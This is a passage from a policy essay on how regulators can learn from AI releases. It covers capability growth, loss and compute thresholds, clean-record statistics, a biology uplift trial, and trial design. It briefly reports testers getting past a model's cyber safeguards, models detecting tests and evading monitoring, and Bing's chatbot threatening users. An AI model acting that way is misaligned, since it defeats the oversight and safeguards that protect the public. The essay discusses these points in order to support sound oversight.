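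The inequality can be used to work out when a rule will arrive too late, but not whether a lesson within range is correct. It also leaves out sudden jumps in progress. If a new training method brings a jump worth *J* months of progress, the condition becomes *g* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *J* ≤ *B*, and a large enough jump puts every lesson out of range however quickly the regulator works.

Nobody knows how many months the buffer lasts, and for some risks there may be none. The UK's AI Security Institute, using inside information, repeatedly got past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, so the safeguards didn't fully contain even the current model. In such a case, the regulator's first job is to get the safeguards repaired, because it has no spare time to study the next model.

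Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, which makes sense only if they had enough buffer to handle a somewhat stronger model. For cybersecurity, where the new model was more capable, Anthropic chose a wider buffer and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests.

Safeguards with a wide safety margin also block honest users, who complain. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). That was a useful lesson from a release, and the change may well have been right. But experience in use will tend to shrink safety margins, because a biologist who can't get an answer writes to the company, whereas nobody can point to an attack that a wide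 margin prevented. A developer that adjusts its safeguards only in response to what it can see will gradually remove the margin that the safety of later models depends on.

### How fast models are improving

The condition is very sensitive to *g*, and the evidence about *g* conflicts. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, by how long those tasks take people. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months, down from seven. A six-month buffer that a developer set at the old pace would now last three months.

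Other abilities are growing more slowly. METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A regulator should therefore estimate *g* separately for each ability it cares about, though METR researchers report that abilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

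AI may also be speeding up its own improvement. Newsroom America reports METR's estimate that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. METR had unusual access to the company for this study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A legislature choosing a value of *g* from public information would be relying on a conclusion it couldn't check.

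On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from text. The loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the results for 13 models, which OpenAI had measured on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

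If *g* were 7, a six-month buffer would last 26 days. It would be a mistake to put the number into the inequality, though, because loss is not capability. A developer trains a model further after pretraining, mostly by reinforcement learning, and that stage can add a great deal of ability while leaving the loss where it was. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in a reply to OpenAI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, reported his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability:

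| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than the other three | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, but the reasoning models o1 and o3 were more capable. A law that barred models with a loss below some threshold would have barred GPT-4.5 before o3.

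Loss can also mislead over longer periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone judging progress by loss alone would have thought it had nearly stopped, even though reasoning models arrived during those years.

The recent acceleration may also be less alarming than it looks. A LessWrong user called gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, the steep part of the line is a one-off catch-up and shouldn't be projected forward. gw treats this as the leading explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. It fits a finding from a METR research note, reported by the Swedish site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open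 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that two broad indices of capability show no break when the loss began to fall faster. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so the indices can rise steadily while the loss moves in jumps. Techkoll also reports that the speed-up ranges from a factor of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

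Loss may still be useful as a warning. If pretraining has improved sharply, reinforcement learning will start from a stronger model, and a regulator might shorten its timetable before the capability indices move. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further and proposes loss as a shared measure that developers could use in common safety standards. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each developer would promise not to cross a certain limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would slow *g* in the inequality until the safeguards caught up, instead of asking regulators to work faster.

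Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees problems beyond the missing stage of training. A developer could change its methods so that the loss looked worse without the model being any weaker. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Alongside loss, he would track a model's general ability after all training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what a regulator needs to know, but they depend on tests, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

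### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer reports that people have used its model 3,000 times without harm. If each use independently had a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm would be (1 − *p*)^3,000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. We can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of harm is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. More generally, the upper limit after *n* uses without harm is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

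With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a popular service that handles a million uses a day could still have a thousand harmful ones. The developer would need three million clean uses to bring the limit down to one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the developer would have detected every harm. If it detects only a tenth of them, its clean record puts an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of *detected* harm, and the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100. More generally, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/(*nd*), where *d* is the share of harms that the developer detects. For covert misuse, *d* could be very small, which is why OpenAI could infer so little about state agencies from months without strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse.

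Uses are seldom independent either. If 100 people each used the model 30 times, and whether harm occurs depends mainly on who is using it, the developer has about 100 independent observations rather than 3,000. If it saw no misuse, it could conclude only that at most about 3 per cent of such people would misuse the model. For the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI chose about 20 partners from organisations it knew. Even if it had drawn them at random from all its customers and found no misuse, up to 14 per cent of customers could still have been misusing the model.

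The limit applies only to that model and those uses. To extend it to a stronger model, a regulator has to know why the record was clean. The model may have been unable to cause the harm, in which case the record will become worthless once a successor can cause it. The safeguards may have stopped people who tried, which would be encouraging about the next model if it has the same safeguards and isn't much better at helping people get around them. Or perhaps nobody tried, because the model wasn't yet good enough to be worth misusing.

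The usage log alone is often not enough to show which of these explanations is correct. Testers can tell the first from the other two by switching off the model's safeguards in a laboratory, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and seeing whether it can then do the dangerous task. A log of refused requests would help to tell the other two apart. If a company publishes its clean record without either the test results or the log of refusals, a legislator has no basis for expecting the next model's record to be clean too.

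Evidence of harm carries over to more capable models better than evidence of safety does. If people have already used a weak model to write convincing phishing emails, a stronger model will almost certainly be able to write them too. Developers can fix particular failures, so the harm may become less common, but officials don't need to wait for the next release to know it is possible.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

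One trial shows how quickly a careful result can become hard to apply. Policymakers have worried that AI could help people without scientific training make biological weapons, partly because models do very well on written biology tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

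Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. People with AI may have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as people without it.

Other results suggested some benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance. They also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible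 range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase the number of novices who could complete the work, but gave a modest advantage.

This trial is much better evidence than a usage log because it had a comparison group and the researchers set out the main analysis in advance. They also turned off the models' safety classifiers, so the result reflects what the models could do, not how well the safeguards worked.

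But the paper appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Assuming a six-month buffer and normal progress, the lesson was out of date before a legislator could read it. Hong and colleagues worked at a reasonable pace, but growing cells and training people to work safely take time, and regulators can't do much to speed them up.

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Two months later, it reached the same conclusion about whether Mythos 5.2 could replace such experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden advance beforehand.

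Anthropic's judgement is compatible with the trial's result, because the company assessed a newer model and used a different standard. A model can give meaningful help to people who still fail to finish the work. The judgement also doesn't prove that novices would now succeed. Testing that would require repeating the trial with 2026 models, and the new result would gradually become outdated too. Still, a legislator who had relied on the trial to leave biology out of a law in 2026 would have disagreed with a leading developer's assessment of its own model within seven months.

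Some of the trial's findings should hold for more capable models even if its headline result does not. On the task that required designing pieces of DNA, models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, a weakness that better models may well overcome. Participants also needed manual skill and familiarity with the equipment, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. Better text from a model may help less with those needs. The difference between written tests and laboratory work may also persist, and it gives regulators reason to be wary of inferring practical danger, or its absence, directly from test scores.

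### Thresholds based on computing power

Compute thresholds are the clearest case of a lesson about models that legislators have already written into law. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), they were useful because the computing power used to train a model tended to indicate its loss, abilities and risks, and a regulator could calculate it without running any tests. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which it increases tenfold in 20 months. Less than two years of growth therefore separated the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations from the American one of 10²⁶.

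The thresholds rest on what researchers had seen up to 2023, when developers improved models largely by scaling up pretraining. As the first laws were about to take effect, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning to other methods. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar observation in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining as its predecessors, and OpenAI soon retired it. Developers instead trained existing models further with reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5.

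This change weakens the thresholds in two ways. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that reasoning training probably adds more ability per unit of computing power than pretraining does. A given number of operations therefore no longer corresponds to a given level of ability. Reasoning models also become more capable when they use more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't measure. If one customer pays for a few seconds of reasoning and another pays for several hours from the same model, only the second might be able to do something dangerous with it.

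In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is below the threshold in California's SB 53, but the law also counts later fine-tuning, which McCandlish's figures may leave out. If his figures are comparable, several of the world's most capable models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, and that law does not require the system cards Anthropic publishes for them.

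More efficient training would have caused the same problem eventually, even without reasoning models. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same level of ability. A level that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below the European threshold too. Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but they would then regulate more and more small developers, including some whose models are inefficient and weak.

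The thresholds still have some use. A company that can afford 10²⁶ operations is still worth watching, and one that has trained such a model remains a frontier developer under California's SB 53 whatever it does next. The law's other test, annual revenue above $500 million, has held up better because it describes the company rather than the technology. But to identify powerful *models*, officials will have to measure what the models can do.

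### Which lessons last longest

Lessons about models, about users and society, and about rules and institutions seem to become outdated at different rates.

| Lesson | Kind | What would put it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices to complete the core laboratory tasks | Model | A model that makes fewer errors in design |
| Training above 10²⁶ operations identifies the most capable models | Model | Reasoning and more efficient training, which already have |
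| GPT-3's customers misused it in ways that OpenAI had not expected | Users | New abilities that make other kinds of misuse pay better |
| Broad biology filters obstruct honest researchers | Model and users | More precise filters, or a change in what researchers ask |
| Written tests don't reliably predict success in the laboratory | Institutions | Tests that somebody has checked against laboratory results |
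| A developer can withhold the evidence behind an outside assessment | Institutions | A law that guarantees publication or official access |

Lessons about what a model can't do become outdated first, because developers are working to remove those limits. Lessons about users should last longer, since people's motives change slowly. Fraudsters will still want money, but how they use a model to get it depends on what the model is good at. OpenAI's record of medical spam from GPT-3 is therefore a poor guide to how they would use an agent that can run a whole business. The more lasting lesson from GPT-3 is that developers can be wrong about how a model will be misused, so regulators have reason to require open-ended monitoring as well as filters for known dangers.

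Lessons about rules and institutions appear to last longest. The next model will not change a company's reasons for redacting its secrets, the wording of a legal definition, or the months that may pass before an incident is reported. Such lessons usually hold until somebody acts on them. For example, OpenAI discovered failures when its own staff used a model, and one lesson was that developers should look for problems during internal use, whichever model they are testing.

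However, an institution that copes with the current volume of work may be overwhelmed by the volume the next model creates, as the software maintainers in Project Glasswing seem to have been. A lesson about a rule is also less durable if it depends on a lesson about models. A rule that developers must report dangerous incidents promptly could serve for decades, but a version limited to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations began to fail within about a year of becoming law. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the duty in the statute and letting an agency revise the threshold. If the buffer is six months and observation takes three, the inequality above gives the agency three months to make the revision.

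## Designing releases whose results can change a rule

An agency with only a few months to revise a rule needs evidence that clearly supports one explanation over the others. Few releases have produced any. Nobody can say whether staging GPT-2 prevented harm, or what the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 achieved, because there was no similar group of people who got the model on different terms. To count as an experiment, a release needs:

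- a question fixed in advance, with the answer that would lead to each possible rule;
- a comparison group that gets a different version, or gets the model later;
- an outcome measure precise enough for two people to count the same harms;
- access to the raw data for somebody independent of the developer;
- a stopping rule, which sets out what results would end the trial early;
- a commitment to publish the result even if the safeguard made no difference.

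### A vaccine trial as a model

Vaccine makers have run experiments like this for very rare harms. In 1998 American regulators licensed a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The trials before licensing had not linked it to intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Once it was in general use, researchers found about one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

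The drug company Merck was developing a rival vaccine at the time. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how the company tested it on about 70,000 infants in 11 countries, half of whom received a placebo. Merck proposed the criteria for calling the vaccine safe, and a committee of outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration approved them unanimously before the trial began. Doctors who didn't know which infants had received the vaccine judged every suspected case against a written definition. A separate safety board then looked up which group the infant was in and, after each confirmed case, recommended whether to continue the trial. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and lost track of fewer than one infant in a thousand.

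Merck also simulated the trial beforehand to estimate how often the stopping rule would be wrong. The rule would have stopped the trial of a harmless vaccine about 6 per cent of the time, and the trial of one as risky as the withdrawn product at least 85 per cent of the time. In the real trial, the risk was similar in both groups. Regulators still asked for two more studies after licensing, because infants in ordinary use might differ from those in the trial.

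Merck ran this trial on its own product, and several of the people who described it worked for the company. The result is still credible because Merck had committed to a definition of failure and other people decided what counted as a case. That is encouraging for AI, since developers will usually have to run such trials themselves. But they seldom disclose enough for outsiders to check their tests this way. CDT, an American civil-liberties organisation, told California's expert working group in 2025 that a summary rating such as "low" or "medium" risk is of limited use. It wanted enough scientific detail for independent experts to replicate the test.

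Merck's trial took four years and tested the same vaccine throughout, but an AI developer would replace its model several times in that time. An AI trial should therefore usually test a safeguard that several models can share, and record which model each user had. It could also be much faster, because a popular service can enrol more people in a day than Merck did in years.

### How many users a trial needs

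Suppose 2 in every 10,000 users of the bill-paying assistant lose money to fraudsters during a trial. The regulator wants to know whether delaying the first payment to any new recipient by a day would halve this rate. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the trial's power. *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of users needed in each group:

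*n* = [1.960√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ is the rate of harm without the delay, *p*₂ is the rate with it, and *p̄* is the average of the two. The numbers 1.960 and 0.842 correspond to the 5 per cent and 80 per cent that the regulator chose. The formula gives about 235,000 users in each group. For a safeguard that halves a rare harm, it reduces to roughly *n* = 47/*p*₁, so the test needs ten times as many users if the harm is ten times rarer.

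| Harm without the safeguard | Harm with it | Users in each group | Expected victims in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per 100 | 1 per 100 | 2,300 | About 70 |
| 2 per 10,000 | 1 per 10,000 | 235,000 | About 70 |
| 2 per million | 1 per million | 23.5 million | About 70 |
| 2 per 10 million | 1 per 10 million | 235 million | About 70 |

The last column matters more than the number of users. However rare the harm is, about 70 people must suffer it before the trial can show that the safeguard halves its rate. This is tolerable if the harm is a lost payment that the company refunds. If the harm is an attack that kills thousands of people, no trial of this kind would be acceptable, even if the developer had enough users.

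Merck managed with 70,000 infants because it was looking for a much larger effect. Its stopping rule would almost certainly have caught a vaccine that multiplied the risk by six, but might well have missed one that doubled it. AI regulators will often care about increases smaller than a doubling. A trial also needs more users if the developer misses some of the harm, and twice as many if it detects only half the fraud in each group.

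Counting near misses instead of losses can make a trial much smaller. Suppose that, for every user who loses money, another hundred have a suspicious payment that their bank blocks in time. The rate of near misses is then 2 per 100, and the regulator could detect a halving with about 2,300 users in each group. This works only if the delay reduces losses by the same proportion as near misses. It may not, because fraudsters who can get past the bank may also be more likely to wait out the delay. The regulator should check this once in a large trial before relying on near misses in small ones.

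Trials with the public therefore suit harms that are fairly common, fixable, and detectable by the developer. Fraud, bad financial advice, wrongful refusals and careless approval of payments are good candidates. The developer of a very large service might study harms as rare as a few per million. For rarer harms, regulators need evidence from near misses that resemble the real harm, or from laboratory tests of whether a model can cause it at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts such evidence, listing modelling, simulation and adversarial testing alongside observed harms. Some catastrophic harms have no informative near misses, and laboratory tests can show only that a model might contribute to them. A government then has to decide how much precaution to take without knowing how often the harm would occur.

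### Releasing a product in one region first

Many effects of AI reach people who don't use it. If half the job applicants in a city get a better writing assistant, the other half face stiffer competition, and comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefit. A developer can avoid this error by releasing the product in some regions before others and comparing whole regions.

In 2023, the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts petitions with AI, 11 weeks before users in Australia got it. Change.org did not intend this as an experiment, but Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used the delay to measure the tool's effects in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They drew on a collection of 1.5 million petitions and registered their main analysis in advance.

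Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. If the share of petitions that attract a comment falls by 3 percentage points in the early countries and by 1 point in Australia over the same weeks, the estimated effect of the tool is a 2-point fall. This estimate is valid only if the share would have changed by the same amount in the early countries and Australia without the tool. Corpus and colleagues checked that the trends had been parallel before the launch.

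When petition writers had access to the tool, the typical petition was 49 per cent longer, and petitions were more alike. Independent raters thought the petitions were better written and more persuasive, but they were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a comment. The share with a comment fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. A company that had chosen text quality as its outcome measure could have reported a success.

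A regulator should also ask the developer to keep a simple log of which users had which version of a tool, and when. Before fully launching its tool, Change.org spent 26 weeks trying out versions on some users. Corpus and colleagues had to leave those weeks out of their analysis because they didn't know who had access. Such a log would have more than doubled their data from after the tool's introduction.

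Four countries are too few for a randomised trial. If a regulator randomly divides six regions into two sets of three, there are 20 possible divisions, so even the most extreme result in either direction would occur by chance one time in ten. With eight regions, there are 70 divisions and the chance falls to one in 35. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, therefore give eight groups as the minimum and recommend many more. They also warn that people in the same group tend to resemble each other, so each person adds less information. If the regulator assigned whole companies of 1,000 staff to the payment trial, even a correlation of 0.001 between colleagues would roughly double the number of users needed.

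A developer that plans to release its product everywhere could release it region by region in random order, a design known as a stepped wedge. Regions still waiting for the product then serve as a comparison for those that already have it. The usual analysis assumes that the product has its full effect immediately and that the effect lasts. That would be a poor assumption for the bill-paying assistant, whose users took months to start approving payments without reading them.

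### When the groups mix

Regional comparisons fail if people in the region where a product is released later get it early anyway. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France. Among Italian programmers affiliated with an organisation, the chance of publishing a new software version on a given day fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Other measures of the programmers' output showed no clear change. Italians' use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on productivity. A study that treated Italy as a region without ChatGPT that month would therefore have counted some users as non-users.

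People get around longer restrictions too. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained software to recognise ChatGPT's style in the summaries of scientific papers, and estimated that scientists in the restricted countries used ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere. This is probably because a Chinese scientist, for example, has more to gain from help with writing in English. The software could have mistaken some human writing for ChatGPT's, but it made similar numbers of these mistakes for both groups of countries on papers written before ChatGPT existed.

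Leakage of this kind makes an effect look smaller than it is. If 30 per cent of the comparison group in the payment trial also had their first payments delayed, perhaps because their banks had introduced the same rule, the group's rate of harm would fall from 2 to 1.7 per 10,000. The trial would then need about 430,000 users in each group instead of 235,000.

Criminals can cause the opposite error. Suppose the delay drives away half the fraudsters who target the protected group, and they all target users without the delay instead. The fraud rate falls from 2 to 1 per 10,000 in the protected group and rises from 2 to 3 in the other. The delay would appear to cut fraud by two-thirds, even though total fraud had not changed. To detect this, the regulator could assign whole regions and count fraud against everyone who lives there, including people who have never used the assistant. This would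 not account for fraudsters who work across borders, who are common online.

### Models that came late to Europe

Companies have released many models later in Europe than in the United States, and have not released some there at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 and found 68 delays or non-releases. About 11 per cent of releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, so the 68 apparently count the two markets separately. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or unsupported languages.

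The study is good evidence that Europeans have sometimes waited for models. It found that Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU, and that models that handle images, sound or video seemed to face greater barriers than those that handle only text. The longest wait for a model that led the field at the time was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU, though developers there could use it through its API from the first day.

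It is weaker evidence about why companies delayed. GovAI inferred the causes from public sources, and a company that isn't ready to launch may prefer to blame the law. Comparing the EU with the UK is more informative, because their data protection laws are similar but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are stricter enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If so, regulators could shorten some delays by explaining the existing law sooner, without weakening it. But the two markets also differ in size and languages, which may have affected companies' decisions too.

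The delays can't show whether Europeans were better or worse off, because GovAI measured access, not harm or benefit. To find out, researchers would have to choose an outcome, such as reported fraud, and check whether it changed differently in Europe while a model was available only elsewhere. Even then, the result might not apply to other models, because the companies chose which ones to delay and may have held back those with the greatest privacy problems.

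GovAI researcher John Lidiard said that legislators should consider delayed access when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). That is reasonable, because delay is a real drawback. But GovAI's study provides little evidence about delays caused by the AI Act, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period and nobody could yet enforce them. GovAI found no delays in the first five months of 2026, except for models that companies gave only to selected partners.

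Europe could get more out of future delays. If a model reaches Americans ten weeks before Europeans, European officials have ten weeks to study incidents in the US, decide what to measure at home, and collect baseline figures before the European launch. They would need to know the launch date in advance, which a company could give them in confidence.

### Consent and people outside the trial

Merck could ask parents for permission, and the advisory committee made it revise the consent form so that parents would understand the danger under study. An AI developer can ask its users in the same way. It shouldn't hide the request in its terms of service, and anyone who refuses should be able to keep using the ordinary product. Releasing by region doesn't remove the duty to ask. Hemming and Taljaard warn researchers against randomising whole groups in the belief that this avoids the need for individual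 consent.

They also consider it unethical to expose people to a trial's risks unnecessarily, either by enrolling more participants than the question requires or by using a biased design that makes the results uninformative. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) similarly argues that researchers running AI field experiments owe participants a careful design because the experiments affect them directly. The sample-size calculation is therefore part of the ethical review, and a trial can be faulted for being too small as well as too large. A payment trial with 5,000 users in each group, for example, would expect an average of one victim in one group and 0.5 in the other, so it would put people at risk and reveal almost nothing.

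Another difficulty is that the comparison group goes without a safeguard that may work. This is easier to justify if the safeguard is new and nobody knows whether it helps, since the group is then no worse off than without the trial. It is much harder to justify removing a safeguard that already protects people just to measure its effect. The regulator could instead compare the existing safeguard with a stronger version, or test its removal on simulated users.

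People outside the trial are the hardest to protect. A user of the assistant can agree to a higher risk of fraud, but someone who receives a fake invoice written by the model hasn't agreed to any risk. A regulator could require the developer to set aside money for outsiders who are harmed, and require the safety board to count their losses when it decides whether to stop the trial. The regulator could also exclude abilities that mostly endanger outsiders. The EU's AI Act allows some tests in real conditions outside a sandbox if the plan is approved and participants give informed consent, but people who don't know about a test can't consent to it.

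A stopping rule protects people only if stopping the trial ends the danger. A developer can end the danger from a hosted assistant by switching it off, but nobody can recall open weights, and ending a trial wouldn't stop a pathogen from spreading. When the danger would continue after the trial, making the trial smaller doesn't reduce the danger proportionally, because one participant may be enough to cause the whole harm.

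People can also die while regulators wait for better evidence. India licensed its own rotavirus vaccine in 2014, although the trials had been too small to assess the risk of intussusception. Rotavirus was killing roughly 40,000 Indian children under five each year. The government introduced the vaccine gradually, and *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* found no increased risk among infants monitored in three states. The decision was defensible because the harm from the disease was certain and severe, the possible side effect was rare, and officials could stop giving the vaccine. An AI developer that wants approval on similarly incomplete evidence should have to show a comparably clear benefit.

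### Turning a result into a rule

Officials can ignore even a very good trial. The surest way to prevent this is to decide beforehand what each result would change. A regulator could issue a temporary rule that delays first payments by a day, becomes permanent if the trial shows that the delay cuts fraud by at least a quarter, and lapses otherwise. The developer would then know what each result would lead to before anyone saw the data, and neither side could easily change the threshold afterwards.

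A sunset clause does something similar for a whole law, by making it expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It works best if that date falls shortly after the trial's results are due. But a useful law can lapse because legislators are busy or divided, and companies that dislike it can end it just by delaying the vote. A scheduled review, like the one SB 53 requires of its definitions, avoids that danger because the law stays in force, but legislators can leave the law unchanged whatever the review finds.

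Delegated powers, which let an agency update details such as a threshold or a test method, are usually the fastest way to change a rule. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states can object. Companies may find it easier to influence an agency's technical decision than a public vote, so the agency should publish the evidence behind each change.

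The MARLA cycle, in which officials map, assess, report, learn and adapt, is an attempt to connect these routes for the AI Act. Buscemi and colleagues describe it as running at three levels, which move at very different speeds. A company can change its own tests in days or weeks. National guidance may take months, and amendments to technical standards or the Act take years. By then, the system that produced the evidence may no longer exist. Codes of practice and recommendations from the European AI Board, where member states are represented, can sometimes be used in the meantime because they don't require legislation.

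Computing costs limited Covenance's sandbox tests. Under MARLA, the authority running the sandbox would report this problem to the EU's AI Office, and the Commission could then change the terms of participation. Buscemi and colleagues say that without such a process the finding would remain "an anecdote in a single exit report". The process is still only a plan, because no real national authority ran the pilot.

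This path could also let negative results disappear, because the Commission and the AI Office can read a sandbox's exit report only if both the company and the national authority agree. A company whose safeguard failed has a reason to refuse. National authorities must still publish annual reports or summaries, and they could use these to list every trial they started, including those that failed or that a company abandoned.

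MARLA fits frontier models less well than it fits products such as Covenance's. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, so usually no national authority compares cases and filters the evidence first. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to risks, but it has no supervisory powers. Having fewer steps might make the process faster, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice that the office had misread a result. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that using MARLA improves outcomes, which would take a separate controlled comparison.

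### How much evidence should come first

Almost everyone in AI policy says rules should rest on evidence. Tran and colleagues point out that two recent American administrations with very different views of regulation have both said so. People disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is missing.

Some people want harm demonstrated before governments write new rules for AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them and argues against their position. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of other computer systems. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 partly because there was little scientific evidence that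 advanced models cause mass casualties. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to check them against.

Their case is stronger than critics sometimes admit. A rule has drawbacks from the day it takes effect, such as the delayed release of AI models in Europe. If nobody measured the harm beforehand, nobody can tell whether the rule reduced it, so a mistaken rule may last for decades. People can also imagine far more dangers than a government could regulate.

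Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so waiting for more of it favours some risks over others. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can measure easily, and a long run of success can hide a serious fault. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, and the same reasoning limits what a clean record can prove about a model.

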